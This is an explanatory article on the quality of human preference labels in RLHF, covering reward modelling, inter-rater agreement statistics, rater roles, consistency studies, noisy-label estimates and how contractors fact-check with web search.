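# Label quality in human feedback data: how web search, group consensus and peer review affect RLHF labels

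## How a rater's judgment becomes a training label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Companies pay raters to compare responses, and a second model learns to predict the raters' choices. The companies then train the AI model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of the method in 2022.

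A label is the record of one judgment. It may say only "A is better", without showing how the rater decided. The rater may have guessed, looked the matter up, deferred to a colleague or accepted a reviewer's correction. Some of these processes make labels more accurate, but others only increase agreement among raters. Little public research follows labels through a commercial labelling operation. Outsiders know about the basic process mostly from developers' own papers, and the evidence on the later steps comes largely from related fields such as fact-checking and crowdsourcing.

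### From a choice to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It starts with a language model already trained on human-written examples of good answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a rater judges which are better. Each judgment between two responses is a preference label. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, so a rater who misreads one prompt can spoil all of its pairs.

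The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The AI model is then trained without raters. It answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm shifts the AI model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these trials on about 31,000 prompts, all without human labels.

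The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives it by giving each response a positive "strength" and setting the chance that a response wins equal to its share of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward(A) − reward(B)

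The predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of d, the reward for A minus the reward for B, or 1/(1 + e^(−d)). In Lambert's example pair, which answers the question why the sky is blue, response A explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and response B says "it's basically just physics". Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. Training then penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so the less expected label changes the scores more.

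The formula can also be used to work out the gap from the raters' labels. If three raters out of four choose A, the gap that best fits their labels is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If all four choose A, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, and only the limits of training stop the gap from growing (developers usually go through the data just once). So when a discussion turns a three-to-one split into one agreed answer, it removes the dissenting label that would have limited the gap.

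Some evidence suggests that the formula describes real raters well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the predicted probabilities with the choices of Anthropic's raters. Reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness matched closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. A model could do equally well on this test if the raters were wrong, because the test only measures how well it predicts their choices. Lambert also points out in *Preference Data* that a preference label only marks the chosen response as better than the alternatives on screen, and all of the responses may be incorrect.

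### The path of a label

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. Response A gives 1869 in one plain line. Response B gives 1859, the year digging began, in a well-written paragraph. A label on this pair could go through six steps.

1. First rating. A rater reads both and picks B, which reads better. Because the rater has seen nobody else's judgment, this is an independent label.
2. Web search. The rater looks up the date and switches to A.
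3. Second rating. Another rater judges the pair without seeing the first label. With enough raters, someone can count the votes and record a majority label.
4. Discussion. Raters who disagree talk until they settle on one answer, a consensus label. Alternatively a further person decides the case, which is adjudication.
5. Review. A colleague sees the finished work and approves, corrects or rejects it. This is peer review, and it carries a risk that a second independent rating avoids: anchoring, the pull of an answer one has already seen.
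6. Audit. The company compares a sample of labels with gold labels, meaning answers it treats as correct, and may retrain or drop raters who miss too many.

Few labels go through every stage of checking. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater label most of the InstructGPT comparisons, though raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues noticed that these raters often preferred responses with broken web links.

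*OSReward* (2026), which tests reward models that judge AI agents' work on a computer, uses a much longer labeling process. Three raters independently judged each recorded task and had to write down their reasons. When they disagreed, experienced researchers could read those reasons before deciding on a label. The team later rechecked a hard subset. The process took nine people roughly 800 hours, an effort that is easier to justify for gold labels used in testing than for bulk training data.

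Most of what commercial vendors do is not public. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer expects to discard more labels from the early batches because of poor quality. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the method behind it.

### Three kinds of question

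Whether any of these steps improves a label depends on what the rater has to decide.

Some questions concern checkable facts, such as the year a canal opened. Others ask the rater to apply a written guideline. OpenAI's instructions for its final InstructGPT evaluations told raters to favour the more truthful and harmless response in most cases. The exception was when the other response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Raters have to decide how these terms apply to borderline pairs. Other questions are matters of taste or value that no reference work can settle. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different AI model.

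For a checkable fact, a better label is a correct one, so accuracy has its ordinary meaning, the share of labels that match the right answer. One rater with a good source can be right even when five raters without one disagree.

When a label depends on a guideline, the right answer is whatever the people who wrote the guideline would decide on a careful reading. Web search helps little with this, but a correction from someone who knows what they intended can help a lot. The right answer can also change when the guideline does. OpenAI told its raters to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same pair of responses could correctly receive opposite labels under the two instructions.

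When a label records a matter of taste, such as which of two poems is better, there is no correct answer to check it against. The label can still be bad if the rater was careless or reported someone else's opinion, but a second rater's preference for the other poem doesn't show that the first rater was wrong. Improving the data therefore depends on who the raters are and whether the dataset as a whole preserves their disagreement. A soft label preserves it by recording, for example, that 60% of raters preferred poem A, rather than only that A won.

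Real comparisons mix facts, guidelines and taste, but the rater records only one choice. In the canal example, the date is a fact, the guideline determines how heavily a wrong date should count against helpful prose, and the grace of the prose is a matter of taste. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI paper, notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts were similar.

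### Three roles for raters

Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. Under evidence, raters know something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what a community believes, so it is irrational for the designers to ignore them. Under authority, raters' judgments count because the raters are a representative sample of the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Their decision gives the company a reason to act even if the company thinks the decision is mistaken.

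Each role calls for a different labelling process:

| Role | Whom to hire | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' gold labels, or with other raters | A single winner usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters is a useful sign | A single winner usually suffices |
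| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do not expect raters to agree | Keep the split |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Do not expect raters to agree | A question of fairness; majority rule is one starting point |

The roles do not correspond exactly to kinds of question. Coyne treats raters' judgments about the correct dose of a medicine as evidence about facts, and their judgments about whether a song lyric is offensive as evidence about community standards. Judgments about an assistant's tone fall mainly under extension, because the company has a right to decide how its product talks. Whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election falls under authority, even though who won is a matter of fact, because refusing to say is a political act.

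Authority is the hardest of the three to find in practice. Raters work for the company and answer to it, so they seem to have no independent standing. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. A company could do this in principle, but it would have to select its raters at random and then not interfere, and neither of the two early projects did so.

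Coyne reads OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension, and the way it hired raters supports that reading. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts and asked each candidate which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences," meaning those of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases.

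At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues spot-checked raters' writing instead of filtering raters by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. Checking the writing was easier, and they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with an AI model also judge its responses well. Raters decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset with closer checking. Coyne classes this as evidence because Anthropic's policy was to value what raters think independently of the company.

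Neither project fits its role perfectly. OpenAI's question about cultural groups seeks knowledge that the researchers lacked, which fits the evidence role instead. Coyne also faults Anthropic for discussing hard cases with raters on Slack, a workplace chat service, because this would make the raters less independent. That criticism may be too strong, since Bai and colleagues say the channel was meant to ensure fair pay and catch problems early. The small number of raters is a bigger weakness. When Anthropic chose which raters to keep, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. Twenty people can cover many topics, but each person's quirks strongly affect the data.

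Nobody compared the two policies on the same items, so it is unknown which produced better labels. The answer would also depend on how label quality is judged. Anthropic's raters were later found to agree poorly with the company's own researchers. That would be a failure under the extension view, but under the evidence view it might mean either that the raters were careless or that they saw something the researchers had missed.

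### What human labels are still for

Since 2022, AI models have taken over much of this work. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, one preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than one cent from an AI rater. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, so no rater is needed. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and adds softer criteria such as engaging language. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that an AI judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one reward, so the reward depends heavily on the judge's quality.

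Human preference labels are still in use. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision when answers can't be checked automatically, and Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is not public. Lambert's chapter on preference data lists biases that human labels can carry into a model, including a preference for long answers and for flattery. He also passes on a rule of thumb that understates these biases. It holds that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but share systematic faults.

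In some work, AI also now produces the training signal, and people provide the standard for checking it. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a model on 1,204 health questions using AI-written rubrics and an AI judge, then scored it on 500 further questions against rubrics written by human experts. *OSReward* likewise uses its human verdicts to grade reward models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) asked three ordinary users for their preferences, but only as a sanity check on AI judges. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that human judgments also underlie safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming, which means provoking a model into harmful behaviour to find its weaknesses.

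This shift makes each label matter more, because a wrong gold label lowers the score of every model that gets the item right, while a wrong preference label in a training set is one error among tens of thousands.

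## How to measure whether labels are reliable

Companies usually start checking label reliability by having two raters label the same items and calculating percent agreement, the share of items on which their labels match. Percent agreement is easy to compute, but it overstates reliability because two raters who chose between A and B by coin toss would still match about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

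κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the two raters agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Suppose two raters choose between labels A and B and agree on 80% of items. If each picks A half the time, Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each picks A 90% of the time, Pe is 0.82 and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of −0.11.

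Kappa can be very low when almost every item gets the same label, even when raters agree on nearly all of them, so it is hard to interpret without the label counts. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, two raters checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement and a kappa of 0. On another question, where both answers were common, they agreed on 99.25% of items and kappa was 0.985.

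Cohen's kappa only covers two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number. Alpha also allows for missing labels and can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. Its formula is α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Its values mean much the same as kappa's.

All three statistics measure reliability. James warns that high agreement can come from biased or oversimplified guidelines, and that tight deadlines may raise agreement by pushing raters toward superficial judgments.

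### When one rater yields to the other

Suppose two raters answer a set of yes/no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. Each rater is right 75% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the questions, and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the raters agree on 62.5% of the questions. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

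If the two raters then compare answers and the first always defers to the second, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1. Accuracy is still 75%, because the final labels are the second rater's original ones.

The raters could settle their differences in other ways. They disagree on 37.5% of items, and exactly one of them is right on each of those items.

| What happens on the disputed items | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy |
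|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own labels | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% each |
| One rater always yields | 100% | 1 | 75% |
| Whoever is right always prevails | 100% | 1 | 93.75% |
| Whoever is wrong always prevails | 100% | 1 | 56.25% |

Agreement measured after a discussion or a review therefore gives no information about accuracy. The discussion may have corrected every disputed label or spoiled every one, and the agreement statistics would be identical. (Experiments on discussion, which come later, look at how often the right answer prevails.)

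Agreement between independent labels is more useful. In the example, each rater alone is right 75% of the time, but when the two independently agree, they are right 90% of the time. This gain requires their errors to be independent. If two raters judge the Suez Canal responses without looking up the date, both may pick the better-written one, and their agreement will make a wrong label look reliable.

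### Published agreement rates

In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time on average, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In OpenAI's project the same year, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement, give or take 1.5 points, among the raters who produced the training data.

These figures are old and were never directly comparable. The Anthropic figure measures how often researchers agreed with raters whom Bai and colleagues let interpret "helpful" for themselves. The OpenAI figure measures how often raters agreed with one another, and the company had hired them partly because they agreed with its researchers. A separate OpenAI group that produced no training data reached 77.3%. Researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so expertise in the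 project didn't obviously help. Agreement can also rise during a project. In quality checks for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92% in two months.

Agreement figures from 2025 and 2026 show no clear improvement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 "helpful and harmless" (HH) dataset. Two raters labeled each comparison, choosing A, B or no preference. They made the same choice 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. *TaP* (2025), which also allowed ties, reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 comparisons.

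In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters labelled each item with one of four options. All three agreed on 39.18% of items and two of the three on another 52.54%, so two raters agreed about 57% of the time on average. *SocialArena* calls this highly consistent because all three would agree only 6.25% of the time if they guessed at random, but raters who have read the responses should easily beat random guessing.

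How disputed items are handled can affect an agreement score as much as the raters do. Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64 when they dropped the roughly 13% of items with the widest disagreements. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because raters couldn't agree, and reports an alpha of 0.701. What such a score means depends heavily on whether it describes the labels before or after the removal.

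Dropping disputed items can also distort what the dataset shows. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests AI responses for harm to disabled people, pairs of raters agreed on 382 of 525 items (73%). This is about the same rate as OpenAI's training raters, but the average kappa was only 0.31. The raters labelled 17.5% of the agreed items harmful. Another rater then adjudicated the 143 disputed items and labelled 57 harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Keeping only the agreed items would have removed nearly half of the harmful ones.

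Scores on a scale are no more reliable than choices. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 online workers scored 900 responses. The average alpha between one rater's scores and the mean of the others' was 0.320. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the human mean, at 0.583, but the paper doesn't treat the workers' scores as ground truth, so this doesn't prove that o3's scores are more accurate.

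Low agreement does not necessarily mean that raters were careless. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to mental health prompts, using a shared rubric they had calibrated beforehand. Reliability was poor on every factor, with intraclass correlations (roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses) from 0.087 to 0.295. On one factor alpha was −0.203, so the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

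Interviews showed that these differences came from clinical philosophy. One approach put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and another gave more weight to culture. Some raters consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but it wouldn't settle which philosophy the AI model should follow.

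### Whether raters agree with themselves

Test–retest consistency is the share of items that a rater labels the same way on a second occasion. A rater who reverses an earlier choice with no new information may not have had a firm view, whereas disagreement between raters may simply reflect different views.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of AI responses to their own past queries. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a change.

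Ten people and 75 judgments give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of at least 10 percentage points. But these raters were as well placed to judge the answers as anyone could be, since they had asked the questions themselves. If people match their own earlier choices about two-thirds of the time, a colleague who matches those choices equally often may have exactly the same taste.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found something similar when they had raters compare each pair of responses directly and, on another occasion, score the two responses separately. The two methods produced the same preference 60% of the time. The change of format may itself have affected the answers, so this isn't a pure retest.

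In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from such inconsistency that some labels record no preference at all. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions about which they have no opinion. Their evidence comes from two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 ratings, from 100 raters, of the harmfulness of 150 prompts.

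Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is uncertain because it is 20% in the main results but 55% in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool of pairs.

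Some individual ratings were very inconsistent. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. The evidence on rewording is limited because it covers only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which prompts meant the same thing.

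In the paper's main result, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. No PluriHarms rater scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency across prompts on the same theme instead, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. Raters above the median on this ratio counted as inconsistent.

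They then simulated small labelling teams. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters from the whole pool, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and took the majority label, with a cutoff at 50 points. Compared with the whole pool, using only the more consistent half flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, it overstates the effect of removing the inconsistent raters.

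It is also unclear whether the flipped labels are better. Prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully tells them apart may look inconsistent, while one who scores everything about self-harm at 90 looks consistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, but there were no gold labels to show which half was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

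### Estimating errors with other models

Repeated ratings cost money, so several teams have used models to look for bad labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) scored Anthropic's HH data with eight reward models that had done well on a public benchmark. A model agreed with the rater if it gave the rater's chosen response the higher score. No models agreed with the rater on 7.11% of pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 18.66%. The paper describes these two groups, "over 25%" of the dataset, as having low or no agreement with the models.

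Wang and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They trained ten reward models on the HH data, and the models' average scores contradicted the training labels on about 25% of pairs. As a check, they had GPT-4 label part of the data. Its labels matched the original ones on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores supported the original label least, compared with 95.6% of the 500 where they supported it most.

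*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, flagged 38.97% of HH.

The gap probably exists mainly because the two studies counted different things. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs of responses, while Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 single responses. HH's labels record which response in a pair was preferred. The chosen response in a poor pair can easily be worse than the rejected response in a good pair, so a model that judges responses one at a time will contradict many correct labels. Pan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They flagged 1% to 6% of three datasets that rate each response separately, but 48% of SHP, which, like HH, records choices between responses.

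The share of labels counted as doubtful also depends on the cutoff. In HH, it is 7% if all eight of Yeh and colleagues' models must contradict a label, and 63% if one is enough.

None of these numbers is a measured error rate, because nobody compared the full dataset with gold labels. Reward models have correlated errors, such as a shared bias toward long answers, and their scores may contradict a label that reflects a reasonable preference.

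Yeh and colleagues tested this by having three people re-rate 160 of the pairs, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Some original labels were plainly wrong. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog. But even where all eight models and most of the new raters rejected the original label, the researchers attributed only 64% of cases to mislabelling. The others involved subjective questions, different standards, or two bad responses. That percentage is based on at most 40 pairs.

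Raters' reasons, as well as their labels, are needed to tell errors from legitimate differences of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four raters label how pairs of sentences relate logically, such as whether one follows from the other, and explain each label. The raters later reviewed the explanations, including their own. A label is probably a mistake if the rater rejects their own earlier explanation for it, but may reflect another valid reading if they stand by it. The review revealed errors that had looked like ordinary disagreement.

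### Testing a labelling step

To find out whether a web search, a discussion or a review improves labels, a team has to compare the labels from before and after it:

1. Keep both labels. Save each rater's independent label before the step begins, and save the final label separately.
2. Make gold labels for a random sample of items. The people who make them should see neither the earlier label nor the later one. For factual questions they need good sources, and for questions about a guideline they should be the people who wrote it.
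3. Score both sets of labels against the gold labels, and count the changes in each direction: wrong to right, and right to wrong.
4. Give a sample of the items to fresh raters who know nothing of the earlier labels or the discussion, and see which set their independent labels match more often.

The counts in the third step can reveal problems that a change in accuracy would hide. Suppose 750 of 1,000 labels were right before a review and 780 afterwards. The reviewers may have corrected 30 labels and spoiled none, or corrected 130 and spoiled 100. The second result is much weaker evidence that the review works, because if each of the 230 changes were equally likely to correct or spoil a label, a gap of 30 or more would occur about one time in twenty. The 100 spoiled labels are also worth reading, since they might all come from one overconfident reviewer.

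Raters change some labels when they judge the same items again, even without a step such as web search or peer review. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed about a third of their choices after three days, with no search or discussion in between. To measure a step's benefit, the team should therefore choose at random which items go through it, have the same raters judge the remaining items a second time without it, and compare the two groups.

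Repeat ratings are also useful for routine checks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough. With 20 repeats, though, the margin of error on a rater's consistency is about plus or minus 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to distinguish a good rater from an average one.

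*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used part of this procedure, relabelling its own human-verified gold set in several ways. AI labels matched the gold labels more often when human curation guided the AI model. Some of that gain may come from shared habits, since the same project supplied both the gold labels and the guidance, so it is better to have separate people make the gold labels.

Matters of taste have no gold labels, so the test depends on the fresh raters. If they split 60 to 40 between two poems and the raters who discussed the poems all chose the same one, the discussion has removed a real difference of opinion from the data.

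## How raters check facts on the web

In the Suez Canal example, a rater first preferred the better-written answer and changed the label after looking up the date. Real searches don't always lead to the right label. Raters, journalists and a union have described how fact-checking works on commercial projects, mostly at Google's contractors. Researchers have also tested whether people judge claims better after a search, but most of these tests used news articles or political statements instead of AI responses. They show how searching can change a judgment, but not how often it corrects an RLHF label.

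### Fact-checking at Google's contractors

In 2023, thousands of raters at outside firms such as Appen and Accenture judged answers by Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg article, describes their guidelines. Raters had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, but could rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search". They did not need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness.

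One example in Google's guidelines was an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this as a minor error in context, but a rater has to notice an error before judging how serious it is. Another example concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where missing an error could be dangerous.

Some rating tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes. The *Guardian* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose raters work on Google's AI products, had cut the time for some tasks from 30 minutes to 15. Raters then had 15 minutes to read, check and rate about 500 words. Reading that much takes about two minutes, so if a response contains ten checkable facts, the rater has little more than a minute for each.

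Such time pressure seems to be common. AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. About 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those workers said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. One contractor on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. A rater at another vendor, Telus, said that raters aren't paid for time beyond the estimate, so a careful search can cost them money. The two groups recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted those with complaints. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters, who may never judge an AI response.

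Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. A new rule, first reported by TechCrunch and described in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, required them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

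Google told Engadget that the rule shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters can give useful feedback on things like formatting without knowing the subject. That reasoning holds if the task records formatting separately. But if the task also asks for one overall preference, a rater who knows no chemistry will tend to pick the better-formatted chemistry answer, and that label will be indistinguishable from a chemist's unless the dataset keeps the note.

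Raters who are stuck may not be able to ask a colleague. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic barred content moderators from asking each other too many questions while expecting 97% accuracy. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and that some of the worried raters may have been assessing tone or presentation instead of accuracy. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes a similar reply from Google spokesperson Shira McNamara, who said that the ratings, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems work.

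Taken at face value, that describes evaluation data, which companies use to measure a model after training. A rushed fact check would then distort Google's measurement of its models' accuracy without affecting a reward model. But aggregated ratings can affect training indirectly, for example if Google uses them to choose between two versions of a model. It is also unclear what "directly" rules out, since even in RLHF, ratings affect the AI model only through a reward model.

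The raters told Alba that they didn't know where their feedback went. Some GlobalLogic staff did produce training material. One of them, former teacher Ricardo Levario, graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted instructions for training Google's products, according to Fraizer. The raters' accounts are therefore good evidence about the conditions in which paid people check facts, but weak evidence that any particular mistake reached a reward model.

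### Whether a search improves the judgment

The best-known experiments found that searching online made people more likely to believe false news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which participants in the United States judged whether popular recent articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the gold label.

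The table shows how much searching changed the share of participants who rated an article true, in percentage points.

| Study | Comparison | Time since publication | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3 | Same people before and after searching | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
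| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles only | Up to 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5 | People required to search on Google and non-searchers | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made participants more likely to call an article true, whether or not it was, so the value of searching depends on how many of the articles are false. Suppose raters check 1,000 articles and searching has the effects found in study 1. If half the articles are false, raters will accept about 36 more true articles and 29 more false ones, a net gain of only about 7 correct judgments. If only 100 are false, they will accept about 65 more true articles and 6 more false ones, a net gain of about 59.

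To give a preference label, a rater has to choose the better of two responses. A search that makes both the right and the wrong answer look more credible won't help with that choice, even if it makes the rater more confident. This is an inference, because Aslett and colleagues tested news articles rather than pairs of AI responses.

In study 2, 17.6% of participants who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false or misleading". Studies 2 to 4 had no comparison group that judged the articles twice without searching, so some of this switching may be ordinary inconsistency. But studies 1 and 5, which compared randomly assigned groups, also found that searching made participants more likely to rate false articles as true.

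*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* also found that searching raised belief in both true and false news. But people judged the news more accurately when they could read the whole article instead of only its headline and opening, and when they could see who had published it.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021). They hired online workers to rate how misleading 368 articles were, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group only read the articles. Another group had to search for evidence before rating, and to submit their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. A third group did not search but reviewed up to four links the second group had submitted. Four experienced journalists also searched for evidence and rated the articles.

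| Result | No search | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

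Resnick and colleagues averaged raters' scores to predict another journalist's rating. The last three rows show how many raters they needed to predict it as well as one, two or three journalists could. About 15 raters who did their own searches matched three journalists, while 54 raters without searches did worse than two journalists.

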